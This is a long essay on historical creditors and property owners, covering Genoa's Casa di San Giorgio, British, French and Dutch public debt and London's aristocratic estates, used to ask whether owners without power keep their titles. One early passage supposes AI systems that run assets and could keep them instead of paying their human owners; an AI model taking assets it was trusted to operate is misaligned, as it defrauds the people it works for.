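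The first question is whether the owners who stayed secure also held power. If they did, or if they owed their safety to a banker's influence, as the spinster may have, their long run of payments is little evidence of how owners without power would fare. The hopeful view, that titles can outlast their holders' power, needs cases where owners lost their influence and were still paid for generations. The French nobles only partly support it, because they kept collecting for a long time but then lost their dues all at once.

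There is also disagreement about whether operators could have taken the assets they ran. If a steward pocketed the rents, the landlord could take him to court and hire another. If operators kept paying only because they had no way to keep the asset, their record is poor evidence that AI systems able to keep it would pay too. Cases where operators could have taken the asset and chose not to would be much more encouraging.

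Another dispute is over who could enforce a claim against a state, which usually controls the courts and the army. If titles depend on their holders' power, a state should pay mainly when its creditors are strong or have a strong ally. If shared law protects titles, states should often pay weak creditors too.

Finally, individual cases don't show how many claims failed. Assadi can cite the Indian royal houses that kept their lands under British rule, and his critics can cite the French nobles, but either could be the exception. To find out, someone would have to list all the claims that existed at a given date, including those of forgotten families and lenders, and count how many were still paying a century later.

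## Genoa's Casa di San Giorgio, where creditors came to govern

If titles last only while their holders have power, the safest investors in history should have held power themselves. The shareholders of the Casa di San Giorgio, which managed most of Genoa's public debt from 1407 to 1805, fit that prediction well. Many were widows, convents and charities that only collected dividends. But the larger shareholders elected the Casa's officers, who controlled the taxes that paid those dividends and who governed Corsica for most of a century.

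### From many loans to one

Genoa had borrowed from its citizens since the Middle Ages, usually by giving lenders the revenue of a particular tax. By 1400 it had a jumble of such loans and could no longer afford the interest. The Casa began in 1407, when a French governor ruled the city. A commission converted loans paying 8–10% into shares in a single debt paying 7%, and repaid creditors who objected, according to *Il Banco di San Giorgio ed il suo archivio*. Taviani (2022), in *The Making of the Modern Corporation*, reports that prices fell at the news, and that the managers of one old loan offered the governor 30,000 lire to leave it out.

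The Casa divided the debt into shares called *luoghi*, or "places", each with a face value of 100 lire. Holders could sell or pledge their shares but could not demand repayment, much like the owners of Consols four centuries later. Unlike Consols, the shares had their own taxes assigned to them, mostly on trade and on goods such as salt, grain and wine. The Casa had 44 of these taxes at its foundation and 75 by 1539. In the later fifteenth century they brought in about 300,000 lire a year, nearly four times the city government's entire budget of about 80,000.

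Eight Protectors managed the Casa, normally for one-year terms. Under the rules of 1411, a Protector had to own at least ten shares, and a small group of substantial shareholders and former Protectors chose the new ones. Only men with enough shares could vote in the Casa's elections, whereas every male citizen could vote in the city's. Women could own shares but had no say in how the Casa was run.

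### The dividend of 1463

Early each year, the Casa auctioned the right to collect each tax to private contractors, or tax farmers. A farmer promised a fixed sum, provided guarantees and kept whatever he collected above that sum. If trade was poor he took the loss, although the Casa gave relief for wars and epidemics. Because the farmers had promised fixed sums, by May or June the Casa could add up its income for the year, subtract its expenses and credit the rest to shareholders in a ledger (Felloni 2006, *Il credito all'erario e ai privati*). In 1463 each share earned about 3 lire.

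The shareholder then had to wait for the cash, because the Casa had lent much of it to the government. It paid the 1453 dividend in 1456. In 1460 it promised to pay within 18 months, but it broke that promise. The wait grew to almost ten years by 1553, then settled at a little over five from 1579. The Casa set a fine of 100 ducats for Protectors who paid late, but the fine evidently had little effect.

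People who couldn't wait for their dividends to be paid sold them at a discount. On May 24, 1464, Bigota Cibo bought some of the 1463 dividends from her son Battista at 10 soldi and 6 denari per lira, or 52.5% of their face value. At that price, the 3 lire owed on one share were worth about 1.6 lire in cash. By November another buyer was paying about 66%. The trade looked enough like usury to trouble the Church, but Pope Callixtus III had approved it in 1456.

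Tax farmers were keen to buy unpaid dividends because the Casa accepted them at face value. A farmer could settle 100 lire of his debt to the Casa with dividends that had cost him 52.5 lire. This cancelled many of the dividends the Casa owed, so it needed very little cash when the rest fell due.

Felloni describes the delays as the outcome of a conflict between the government, which wanted the tax money, and the shareholders, who were entitled to it. The shareholders lost, but they hardly seem to have fought, because the loss was gradual and they had a convenient market in which to sell. No one had cancelled their dividends, but the wait could cost them almost half the value. Felloni also counted 284 loans from the Casa to the state between 1453 and 1649. In most of the large ones, the Casa created new shares in return for a new tax. He found no evidence that the state ever repaid a loan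 of this kind.

### Corsica and the Black Sea

Lending to a weak government also brought the Casa land. In 1446 the doge, Genoa's head of government, had run short of money while at war with Benedetto Doria, a merchant turned pirate. The Casa lent 14,500 lire and took the Tuscan town of Pietrasanta as part of the security. A year later it took over Famagusta, the main port of Cyprus, under a contract that gave it full civil and criminal jurisdiction for 29 years. The Casa had a financial reason to want the port, because the port's duties paid the dividends on a Cyprus debt that it managed. The market price of those dividends had roughly halved in a year.

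In 1453, the year Constantinople fell to the Ottomans, the Casa took over Corsica and Genoa's trading posts on the Black Sea, including Caffa in Crimea. It appointed governors, hired soldiers and built fortresses. The Ottomans captured the Black Sea posts in 1475. The dukes of Milan held Corsica for almost two decades before it returned to the Casa, which also acquired several towns nearer Genoa.

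A Genoese finance expert of the time, Giovanni Capello, wrote that the city had two kingdoms, its government and San Giorgio. Niccolò Machiavelli also wrote about this division in his *Florentine Histories*. According to *Debito pubblico, reputazione e tutele dei creditori*, by the economist Michele Fratianni (2006), he saw the Casa as a well-run "state within the state", inside a republic that was neither stable nor united. Throughout the fifteenth century, the Adorno and Fregoso families repeatedly ousted each other from the office of doge, and French kings and Milanese dukes ruled the city in between.

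The Casa handed all its territory back in 1562 and went on paying dividends for more than two centuries, so Machiavelli's view that its power rested on territory seems doubtful. Few records survive of how the Casa reached this decision, but cost was probably the main reason. Felloni calls the possessions "ruinous", and the Casa even agreed to make yearly payments to the state when it gave them up. Its shareholders needed tax revenue much more than they needed possessions such as Corsica, and the Casa kept the salt tax in all the territory it returned.

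### Why Genoa borrowed cheaply

Fratianni argues that the Casa's powers made default unlikely, and that investors therefore accepted lower returns. The government couldn't stop paying by keeping the tax money, because the money went to the Casa first. The Casa's own courts could sentence tax evaders to death. From 1453 each new doge solemnly confirmed its privileges. In 1539 the state made the debt and the taxes behind it permanent, and promised not to introduce new taxes without the Protectors' consent.

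Fratianni's main comparison is with Naples, which belonged to the Spanish crown. Between 1522 and 1598, Neapolitan government bonds yielded on average 5.35 percentage points more than San Giorgio shares. Genoese investors almost certainly knew about the difference, since they held almost a quarter of Naples's debt in 1563. The exchange rate between the two currencies moved too little to explain it. Fratianni concludes that investors wanted a higher yield because of the risk that Naples would default.

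The economic historian Carlo Cipolla instead attributed Genoa's low interest rates to American silver, which poured into the city through its bankers' dealings with Spain and made money cheap. Fratianni replies that Genoese rates were already low before the silver boom began around 1570, and stayed low after it ended. His own argument assumes that investors moved money freely between cities, which he admits is a strong assumption. But the seventeenth-century Dutch also borrowed cheaply, and their main investors also ran the government.

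In Spain, by contrast, Philip II stopped paying his short-term loans in 1575, which came mainly from foreign bankers, but kept paying the long-term debt that his own subjects held. In response, his Genoese lenders refused to transfer his money to the Low Countries, and he reversed his decision in 1578. Philip seems to have paid creditors who had influence at home, and foreign creditors once they had shown they could hurt him.

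The political scientist David Stasavage (2015), in *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, contrasts two explanations for why some early states borrowed easily. The more flattering one is that they had limits on rulers, shared government and transparency. The other is that they gave creditors privileged access to decisions. Genoa fits the second better. Stasavage found that its interest rates fell most sharply after a 1528 reform limited political office to a single class of nobles. Taviani is wary of reading too much into this, because the reform also ended the worst of the fighting between factions, which alone might have reassured investors.

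The shareholders' investment was safe, but it didn't make them rich. The table below shows Fratianni's estimates of their average yearly returns as a percentage of a share's market price. Rounding explains the small mismatch in the second row.

| Period | From dividends | From changes in the share price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1523–1570 | 3.88% | 0.35% | 4.23% |
| 1571–1622 | 2.31% | 3.58% | 5.90% |
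| 1623–1692 | 1.40% | −0.73% | 0.67% |
| 1693–1739 | 1.53% | 0.10% | 1.63% |

A family buying shares in the mid-seventeenth century needed almost three times as much capital to get the same dividend income as one buying a century earlier. Existing holders did better, because the price of their shares had risen in the meantime. Keynes expected dividends this low to bring about the end of the rentier.

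The Protectors also gave away some of the shareholders' money. In 1539 the Casa gave the state shares with a face value of 350,000 lire. In 1590 it gave charities a sum equal to about a fifth of the year's dividends, and after the plague of 1656–57 it stopped collecting its duties on grain and wine for at least three years. Fratianni takes this as evidence that the Casa was a lenient creditor, able to tell a government in real trouble from one merely unwilling to pay. Leniency was easier when those giving up the money and those receiving it often came from the same families.

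### Whose shares were safe

Between 1490 and 1528, more than 80% of the family names among the Protectors also appeared on the city's governing council, the Anziani. There was less overlap among individuals, and only 127 people held both offices within five years of each other. The Sauli family supplied 15 Protectors but no councillors, while the Fieschi supplied 63 councillors but no Protectors. The two groups grew closer after 1528, and ten of the 65 Protectors who served between 1585 and 1594 later became doge.

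Most of the several thousand shareholders had no part in any of this, but the class that held the largest stakes did. A convent with twenty shares, like the spinster with her Consols, may have owed its safety to more powerful holders of the same stock, in this case the Protectors and future doges.

Genoa's ruling families sometimes seized shares from people they wanted to hurt, although in principle no one could confiscate a share, even from a traitor. In 1436 the government took the shares of Milanese citizens and used them to pay a new tax. In 1443 the doge Raffaele Adorno seized investments worth 23,210 lire from the Fregoso family, including its wives, sisters and daughters. Ginevrina, the wife of Ludovico Fregoso, had 6,000 lire in the Casa. The seizure took about five months to complete, which suggests to Taviani that the Casa resisted.

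A third case, in 1448, better supports Assadi's argument about the fear of being next. After a war in which the town of Asti had sided with Genoa's enemy, the government proposed to take its citizens' shares. People close to the Casa objected that this would frighten off other investors. The lawyer Battista de Goano added that nobody could know whether the shareholders were responsible for the war. Historians disagree about whether the government went ahead. Either way, fifteenth-century investors understood that one group's loss could threaten everyone else, although that understanding had not been enough to save the Milanese or the Fregoso.

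Foreign rulers also give some support to the hopeful view. The kings of France and dukes of Milan who took over Genoa had armies the Casa couldn't match, but they usually promised to respect its privileges. Share prices tended to rise when they arrived, probably because investors expected a foreign lord to keep the local factions quiet. In 1510 French officials planned to raise new taxes and keep all the proceeds, which would have undermined the Casa's income, but they dropped the plan after the Genoese protested. But these rulers had reasons besides respect for property, since they governed with the help of powerful Genoese families and the dukes of Milan borrowed repeatedly from the Casa.

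### What Napoleon left

In June 1797 General Napoleon Bonaparte forced Genoa's nobles out of power, and a pro-French Ligurian Republic replaced their government. Its founding agreement guaranteed the public debt and the Casa. Assereto's *Le vicende del Banco tra la fine del regime aristocratico e l'annessione* (2006) reports that the new constitution called the debt a "sacred charge" on the nation, but abolished the Casa's courts and its ownership of taxes. The state took the taxes back that December. Shareholders kept their share titles, but they now depended on a government that their class no longer controlled.

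The new government was soon desperate for money. During 1797 it repeatedly emptied the Casa's vaults and made the directors swear to keep this secret. In 1799 it fixed the dividend at about 4.6 lire a share, the average of the previous ten years, and then nationalized shares that had belonged to religious bodies and some charitable funds. By early 1803 shareholders were receiving no interest. In December 1804 the government tried to revive the Casa with a law that merged all the public debt into 740,150 shares, promised 4.5% interest and assigned taxes to the Casa again. Within months Napoleon had annexed Genoa to France, and in July 1805 he ordered the Casa to close.

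His decree cut the dividend to 1.5 lire a share, about a third of the 1799 figure. It also reduced the debt's face value from almost 144 million lire to about 22 million. This was mostly the same loss expressed as capital, because 22 million lire at 5% interest would yield roughly the reduced dividends on all 740,150 shares. Someone with ten of the old shares, who had received about 46 lire a year before the revolution, was now entitled to 15.

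The shareholders' loss of power explains only part of this. War had ruined trade, French armies were demanding money, and in three years Genoa had to raise about 15 million lire in new loans, when its yearly budget had been about 5.5 million. The Genoese nobles might have defaulted too. Napoleon was also treating the Genoese much as France had treated its own creditors in 1797, when it cut its debt to a third. Still, the shares had survived plagues, civil wars and several foreign conquests while their owners controlled the taxes, and the owners lost most of their income within eight years of losing that control.

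Many holders didn't even get their third. Officials in Paris had to verify each claim, and by the time Napoleon fell they had dealt with only half of the debt France recognized. The other half belonged mostly to charities, colleges and similar bodies, and France in effect cancelled it. The Kingdom of Sardinia, which then took over Genoa, made no further cuts, but it didn't finish settling the claims until 1856.

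## Why British, Dutch and French bondholders fared differently

Like Genoa's shareholders, French and Dutch bondholders lost most of their income in those years. In 1797 the French government kept a third of its debt on its books and replaced the rest with paper that holders could use to buy confiscated land. The paper soon lost almost all its value. When Napoleon annexed the Netherlands in 1810, he cut the interest on the Dutch debt to a third. Britain borrowed enormous sums to fight France but kept paying its bondholders their interest. The British government redeemed its last four undated bonds at face value in July 2015, and some of that debt went back to 1752, according to HM Treasury's *Repayment of £2.6 billion historical debt to be completed by government* (2015).

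Bondholders were equally idle in all three countries, so idleness can't explain why only the British escaped.

The Dutch case looks a lot like Genoa's because its main lenders had also once run the state. After 1795 the Dutch government depended on France, which demanded 100 million guilders, about a third of a year's national income, and made the country feed and clothe 25,000 French soldiers. M for Amsterdam's *Louis Napoleon, King of Holland, 1806-1810* calls the later default the first on the Dutch public debt. By then the lenders had lost control of the state, but the state had also run short of money, and either alone could have caused a default.

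### Tying the king's hands

The best-known explanation for Britain's record starts in 1688, when Parliament's supporters drove out James II and replaced him with William and Mary. Earlier kings had treated lenders badly. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. After the year he paid the interest but refused to return the principal, and then he stopped paying interest too. The lenders didn't get their money back until 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than a million pounds.

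A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to pay his debts, but that reason is weakest during a major war, when he may lose his throne and cares little about his credit ten years later. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that lenders therefore needed rules that would bind the king even when he did not care about his reputation. After 1688 the king could not change the terms of a loan without Parliament, which also controlled taxes and audited spending. He could no longer dismiss judges at will. Each new long-term loan came with a tax to pay its interest. From 1694 the Bank of England handled the government's loan accounts. If the government had stopped paying the Bank interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, which would have disrupted new government borrowing.

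Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 (2–3% of national income) to £16.7 million in 1697 (around 40%), and reached £54 million by 1720. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731, even though a borrower who suddenly wants much more money usually has to pay a higher rate. North and Weingast conclude from this that lenders had come to see default as much less likely.

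In North and Weingast's account, the law protected property because lenders had power. They write that wealth holders "gained a say in each of these decisions" through Parliament. They argue that Parliament didn't behave as badly as the Stuart kings because any change needed the agreement of several bodies, the courts were independent, and the ruling Whig party drew support from merchants. However, most members of Parliament were landowners, who paid much of the tax that went to bondholders and could have lowered their own taxes by defaulting.

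### Forty years of high interest rates

North and Weingast's series of long-term rates begins in 1693, five years after the revolution and during a war, so it can't show whether the revolution itself made borrowing cheaper. Sussman and Yafeh (2006) compared British borrowing costs between 1690 and 1790 with those of other countries in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*. British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability, and they tended to move with Dutch rates. Britain also paid no less than European countries that protected property less well. In an earlier working paper, they reported that Britain's risk premium, the extra interest lenders charge for the risk of not being paid, rose in the decades after the revolution.

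Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, used records of individual loans to the Corporation of London, the city's government, to build a yearly series of the interest rates it paid between 1638 and 1683. London rates fell by 3.5 percentage points during the century and briefly reached 4% in 1680, about the same as in Amsterdam. After 1688 the gap between the two cities opened again and lasted until the 1730s.

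The Corporation is an imperfect stand-in for the Crown because lenders trusted it more, perhaps too much. In 1683, only three years after borrowing at 4%, it stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt, so a low interest rate does not prove that lenders were safe.

These findings seriously weaken the argument from falling interest rates, but have less effect on the argument from the amount of debt. No Stuart king had borrowed anything like £16.7 million, although Sussman and Yafeh note that Britain still had less debt per person than Holland until about 1780. The reforms after 1688 probably made borrowing on this scale possible, but they didn't quickly persuade lenders that their money was safe.

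### The creditors' party

One possible reason for the delay is that the new rules gave power to Parliament, and lenders could not be sure who would control it. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, starts from the conflict between landowners and bondholders. Requiring several bodies to consent to a policy change protects bondholders only if someone in at least one of those bodies wants to protect them, and landowners might control them all. Requiring consent can even make default more likely. If tax revenue falls short and one body blocks both new taxes and spending cuts, the government runs out of money without anyone having voted to default.

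Stasavage argues that bondholders solved this problem by joining the Whigs. Bankers and other "monied men" held only about 10–15% of the seats in the House of Commons, but a review of Stasavage's later book on MR Online calls them "a crucial swing vote". They sided with Whig landowners on religious toleration, a Protestant succession and war against France. In return, the landowners voted for the taxes that paid the interest on the debt. Between 1708 and 1710 a Whig majority in the Commons raised the tax on land even though most of its members owned land. In the surviving voting records, more than 85% of members never crossed party lines. The rival Tories disliked the debt, the land tax and the Bank of England, which had 30 Whig directors and three Tory ones between 1694 and 1715.

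In 1710 Queen Anne replaced her Whig ministers with Tories, who then won a landslide in the Commons. Bank of England shares fell 20% between July and early November, and the government soon had to pay more for long-term loans. The war had begun in 1702 and the constitutional reforms were more than twenty years old, so neither easily explains the timing of these changes. The following year the Tory government made holders of short-term navy debt exchange it for shares in the new South Sea Company. Interest rates dropped substantially after the Whigs regained control in 1715.

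Stasavage also ran a regression on 31 observations of the government's long-term borrowing rate between 1690 and 1730. He measured Whig control by the number of houses of Parliament the party controlled, from 0 to 2, and allowed for inflation, the amount borrowed, special terms on lottery loans and a general trend over time. Each house under Whig control was associated with a rate about 1.04 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.30. The estimate implies a rate about two points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when they controlled neither, which would save the government about £20,000 a year in interest on a loan of £1 million.

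That is a large effect, but it rests on only 31 observations, and the general trend lowered rates by more, about 0.1 point a year or four points over the whole period. The Whigs also came back to power just after a long war had ended. In a follow-up, *Partisan politics and public debt* (2007), Stasavage found that the size of the Whig majority explained the government's credibility better than either political stability alone or a single break in 1715. It is still hard to separate investors' fear of the Tories' financial policies from their fear of a change of king, since some of the more extreme Tories wanted the exiled Stuarts back.

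The Tories disliked lenders, but they kept paying interest to those who held the long-term debt throughout their four years in government. Investors who panicked and sold Bank shares in 1710 lost money. Stasavage's results are therefore better evidence of how worried investors were than of what an unfriendly Parliament would have done.

### Why a French parliament might have defaulted sooner

France suggests that representative government might not have protected bondholders who lacked a party of their own. When Louis XIV died in 1715, he left a severe financial crisis. The Duke of Saint-Simon urged the regent to summon the Estates General, a national assembly that had last met in 1614. As Stasavage points out, Saint-Simon wanted the assembly to default so that the regent wouldn't have to take the blame. Most deputies would come from the provinces, while most creditors were Paris financiers,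 so the deputies would prefer bankruptcy to higher taxes.

The regent defaulted without ever summoning the assembly, so Saint-Simon's prediction was never tested. But he knew French politics well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate in private memoirs. If he was right, a limit on royal power would have made French bondholders less safe.

In a sample of notaries' records from 1682 to 1700, nobles and royal officeholders owned 60% of the French government's debt. But their rank did not let them veto a default, and they had no national party to bargain for them. The regent could threaten creditors with prosecution for usury if they resisted.

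A national bank didn't protect French bondholders. The Scottish financier John Law founded one in 1716, partly on the model of the Bank of England, but he needed the regent's support and issued far too many banknotes. Prices in Paris rose by 70% between August 1719 and September 1720, which sharply reduced the real value of the debt. Stasavage argues that the Bank of England could protect lenders because their allies in Parliament could protect the Bank, while Law's bank had no such protection from the regent.

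The revolutionaries of 1789 began by promising to honor all the old monarchy's debts. Their National Assembly contained very few bankers, and it rejected a plan for a national bank that opponents said would mainly benefit the "bankers and capitalists of Paris". The government then paid for its wars by printing a paper currency, the assignat. Prices in Paris rose by 60% in August 1794. Inflation ruined many French bondholders well before the government formally wrote off two thirds of what it owed them.

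### How British bondholders lost money without a default

British bondholders were owed a sum in pounds, and the government could reduce either the sum or what a pound would buy.

The British government reduced the interest on its bonds through conversion. Since it could repay most of them at face value, it could wait for market interest rates to fall and then offer holders a choice between cash and a lower rate. In 1749 Henry Pelham's government began to bring 4% stock down to 3% in stages. In 1888 George Goschen, then in charge of the Treasury, converted the main 3% stocks to 2.75%, and the rate fell again to 2.5% in 1903. A family that kept £3,000 in these stocks throughout would have seen its income fall from £120 a year to £75. The government broke no promise, because anyone could take the cash, though few other investments as safe would have paid much more.

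The French government had the legal right to repay its 5% bonds and wanted to convert them in the 1820s, but bondholders had enough influence in the legislature to prevent conversion until 1852. They therefore received more than they could have expected if the government had been free to use that right.

British holders of war debt were less fortunate. In 1917 the government advertised a loan with the slogan "unlike the soldier, the investor runs no risk", according to a news report archived by News Sniffer, *UK Treasury to repay final £1.9bn first world war debt*. In 1932 Neville Chamberlain, then in charge of the Treasury, asked holders of about £2 billion of this debt to accept 3.5% interest instead of 5%, a 30% cut in their income from it. The fund managers' blog Bond Vigilantes (2021) calls this a "quasi default" that was voluntary only "on the face of it", because the government presented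 acceptance as a patriotic duty.

Inflation did much more damage. A perpetual bond's yield is its yearly interest divided by its market price. For £100 of 2.5% stock,

yield in percent = 250 ÷ price in pounds

Bond Vigilantes reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the yields on Britain's undated bonds, in percent, rose above their prices, in pounds. For a 2.5% bond, the two numbers are equal at about 15.8, so the price must have been below about £15.80 per £100 of face value.

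Suppose an investor bought £100 of this stock at face value in 1900 and sold it for £15.80 in 1975. For simplicity, assume that she received 2.5% a year throughout and that prices rose to 13 times their 1900 level, or about 3.5% a year on average. The purchase price and the rise in prices are illustrative round numbers.

| | In pounds at the time | In pounds of 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase in 1900 | £100 | £100 |
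| Interest in the first year | £2.50 | about £2.40 |
| Interest in the last year | £2.50 | about £0.19 |
| Sale in 1975 | £15.80 | about £1.20 |

She collected £187.50 in interest over the 75 years, and £203.30 including the sale, but her capital had lost almost 99% of its purchasing power and her income more than 90%. At 3.5% inflation, a fixed payment loses two thirds of its purchasing power in about 32 years, so by the early 1930s her loss would have been as large as the one Napoleon imposed on the Dutch. If her heirs had kept the bonds until 2015, the Treasury would have repaid them £100.

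Savers who expect inflation can demand higher interest or put their money elsewhere, unless the government stops them. It can require banks and pension funds to hold its bonds, limit the interest that other borrowers pay, and restrict investment abroad. These policies are known as financial repression, and the economists Carmen Reinhart and Belen Sbrancia have studied how governments used them to reduce large debts after the Second World War. If a bond pays 3% while prices rise by 5%, even a holder who reinvests all her interest loses half her purchasing power in about 36 years.

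### Whether law or votes protected them

The British government also paid Dutch lenders, who couldn't vote in British elections. *The Interest Rate Effect of Dutch Money in Eighteenth-Century Britain* (Oppers, 1993) describes the Dutch as major lenders to Britain from the 1720s to the late 1770s. They held the same kinds of debt as the Whigs' supporters, and they could refuse to lend again. After 1780 the Dutch stopped supplying new money and began to withdraw some of their old investments, and British interest rates became much more sensitive to new government borrowing. Someone who simply lives on her interest can't threaten to stop lending, because she has no new savings to lend.

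Nineteenth-century Britain is a better test because, as Parliament extended the vote, a growing share of the electorate paid taxes but owned no government bonds. If bondholders had been safe only because they and their allies outvoted everyone else, investors should have demanded higher interest. The political scientists Dasgupta and Ziblatt studied yields on British government debt and found that the risk premium instead fell sharply as the reforms advanced and became law, which suggests that investors feared unrest more than they feared poorer voters. The early reforms still left many people without a vote, though, and wealthy people kept a great deal of influence in Parliament.

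British bondholders' political power seems to have mattered most in the first decades after 1688, when lenders had little reason to trust the new system. Later, bondholders could rely on a long record of payment, the government's need to borrow again, and the fact that rich and poor held the same stock. By 1850 this was enough to protect the title and promised interest of bondholders without political power. It couldn't protect them from a lower rate or a weaker pound, because Parliament could legally allow both.

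Having the vote did little to protect the income of women who held bonds. A spinster who received £90 a year in bond interest in 1850 could not vote, but that income kept most of its purchasing power for decades. Women could vote by 1932, when those who held War Loan lost 30% of their interest, and inflation later eroded most of the value of what remained.

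## London's aristocratic estates after their owners lost political power

The Grosvenors, Cadogans, Portmans, Howard de Waldens and Russells (the Dukes of Bedford) still own large parts of London, although the class that they belonged to and that once governed Britain lost control of Parliament more than a century ago. They are probably the best evidence that owners can keep their property after losing political power. Inflation took most of the value of a fortune held in British bonds in 1900, but a family that owned a few streets in central London did far better because rents and house prices also rose.

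### How five families got their land

The Grosvenors were Cheshire landowners who gained their London land through Sir Thomas Grosvenor's marriage to 12-year-old Mary Davies in 1677. Her father had been a scrivener, a drafter of legal documents, and the family had inherited 500 acres from a rich uncle. About 100 acres were in what is now Mayfair, and the other 400 became Belgravia and Pimlico, according to The History of London's *The development of Mayfair*. The ground was marshy and useful mainly for grazing. History Today's *The Grosvenor Estate, 1677-1977* attributes the Grosvenors' wealth to marriage and calls them "otherwise rather unremarkable".

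The other four families also got their land mainly through purchase, royal favor or marriage, before London reached it.

| Family | Main area | How the family got it |
|---|---|---|
| Grosvenor | Mayfair and Belgravia | Marriage in 1677 |
| Russell (Bedford) | Covent Garden and Bloomsbury | Royal grant of former abbey land in 1552, then marriage in 1669 |
| Portman | Western Marylebone | A judge leased it in 1532 and bought it in 1554 |
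| Cadogan | Chelsea | Marriage in 1717 to a daughter of the collector Hans Sloane |
| Howard de Walden | Eastern Marylebone | A duke bought it around 1710, and it passed by marriage and inheritance to the present family after 1879 |

### Houses that other people built

The families turned fields into streets without paying for most of the houses, by granting building leases. The European Court of Human Rights described the usual terms in *James and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986). A tenant, often a builder, leased a plot, typically for 99 years. He paid a low ground rent based on the value of the bare site, and promised to build a house and hand it back in good repair at the end. He could sell the lease to someone who wanted to live there, who could sell it again. When the lease ended, the landlord got the land and the house, including all improvements, without paying for them. He could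 then let the house on a new lease, often for a large sum in advance.

The Grosvenors began building in Mayfair in the 1720s, around Grosvenor Square, according to the Survey of London's *The Grosvenor Estate in Mayfair, Part 1* (1977).

The landlord's right to get the property back is called the reversion. It is worth very little at first, because it lies so far in the future. If V is what the house would be worth empty and free of any lease, r is the yearly discount rate and n is the number of years left, then

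value of the reversion = V ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

For a house worth £1 million and a discount rate of 5%, the reversion grows like this:

| Years left on the lease | Value of the reversion |
|---|---|
| 99 | about £8,000 |
| 60 | about £53,500 |
| 30 | about £231,400 |
| 10 | about £613,900 |
| 0 | £1,000,000 |

The landlord does nothing to earn this growth. The tenant occupies the house and pays for its upkeep, while the value of the lease falls to zero. Unlike the Bank of England's clerks, tenants possessed the asset and could have profited by staying on. Some must have been tempted to do so in the last years of a lease, but the courts would have evicted them.

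### Heirs who could not sell

A family that had to wait a century to take possession of the houses on its land needed heirs who wouldn't sell the land in the meantime. From the seventeenth century, most great families relied on the strict settlement. When an eldest son came of age or married, he and his father signed a deed that left the land to the father for life, then to the son for life, and then to the son's own eldest son, who usually had not been born yet. After that neither man could sell the estate outright, because each had only a life interest in it. Once the grandson turned 21, he and his father could undo the arrangement together. But a young man with no income generally wanted an allowance, and his father would pay one if he signed a new settlement. The family could repeat this in each generation as long as it had heirs.

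The head of such a family therefore received an income from land that he wasn't free to dispose of. The Settled Land Act of 1882 let him sell it, but the trustees had to hold the proceeds for the family. Later, families used ordinary trusts for much the same purpose. When a case about the Grosvenors' Belgravia estate went to court in 1979, the estate's legal owners were the trustees of the second Duke of Westminster's will. The sixth Duke was one of them, alongside a chartered surveyor and an accountant.

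Trusts can also make taxes easier to bear. Britain now charges 40% inheritance tax on most of a large fortune that passes directly to an heir, but many family trusts instead pay up to 6% of their value every ten years. Over a 30-year generation, three charges at 6% take about 17%, and the trustees know the dates in advance.

### What the landed class lost

In the mid-nineteenth century, landowners and their relatives held most of the seats in the House of Commons, and hereditary peers could block any bill in the House of Lords. The historian David Cannadine, in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), dates the decline of the class from about 1880. Parliament extended the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884, and landed families soon lost their majority in the Commons. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The Liberal government responded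 with the Parliament Act of 1911, which replaced the Lords' veto over most bills with a power to delay them for about two years.

Taxes on inheritance rose as the landowners' power declined. In 1894 a Liberal government introduced an estate duty with a top rate of 8%, which later governments raised to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. Many families sold land to pay the duty, or because they expected to owe it. The Grosvenors sold Pimlico in the early 1950s. The eleventh Duke of Bedford agreed to sell Covent Garden just before the First World War and reportedly put part of the money into Russian government bonds, on which the Bolsheviks later defaulted.

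The landed class also lost most of its share of national wealth. In 1872 Lord Derby, a major landowner, asked for an official count of landowners, hoping to disprove the charge that a handful of people owned the country. The survey of 1873 and its Scottish and Irish counterparts embarrassed him by showing that fewer than 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. The English survey left out London, so it missed the five families' most valuable property. In *Who Owns England?* (2019), the campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. The two figures cover different areas and groups, but they suggest that landed families kept a large amount of land despite selling a great deal.

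The landowners would have lost nearly all their share of national wealth even if they had sold nothing. Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up more than half of Britain's wealth around 1700 and less than 2% by the early twenty-first century. If a class had kept four-fifths of the farmland throughout, its share of national wealth would have fallen from at least 40% to no more than 1.6%. Beren expects human owners' share to be diluted peacefully in the same way.

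Land in central London rose in value instead, as the city grew richer and the families could charge more each time a lease ran out. The London estates kept their owners extremely rich, but with only a small share of the country's wealth. Recent rich lists put the Duke of Westminster's family fortune at around £10 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the well over £10 trillion that British households own together.

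### A right to buy the landlord out

Leasehold enfranchisement is a tenant's legal right to buy the freehold or extend the lease, even if the landlord refuses. Tenants began to demand it around 1880, and members of Parliament introduced several bills between 1884 and 1929, all of which failed. The Lords lost their veto over most bills in 1911, so it can't explain the later failures. As late as 1950, most members of a government committee opposed the idea in principle and thought it impractical. A Conservative government passed a milder law in 1954 that let tenants stay in their homes after a lease ended if they paid a regulated rent.

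A Labour government finally created the right to buy the freehold in 1967. A tenant who had lived for five years in a house held on a long lease at a low rent could buy the freehold for roughly the value of the site, paying nothing for the building. The government argued that leaseholders or their predecessors had usually built the houses and had almost always maintained them, so "in equity the bricks and mortar belong to the qualified leaseholder" and only the land belonged to the landlord. The Conservatives accepted that tenants should be able to buy, but called the price confiscatory.

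The 1967 Act covered all but 1% or 2% of the 1.25 million leasehold houses in England and Wales. The exceptions were the most expensive houses, many of which were on the great London estates. The government left them out partly because some tenants would have made large profits. When Parliament extended the Act to some of these houses in 1974, it set a price closer to market value.

Later governments removed most of the remaining exemptions. In 1993 a Conservative government gave flat owners the right to buy their building's freehold together, or to add 90 years to their own leases. The sixth Duke of Westminster left the Conservative Party in protest. In 2002 a Labour government dropped the requirement that owners live in the property. It also created commonhold, in which flat owners jointly own and run the building with no landlord, but developers hardly ever used it.

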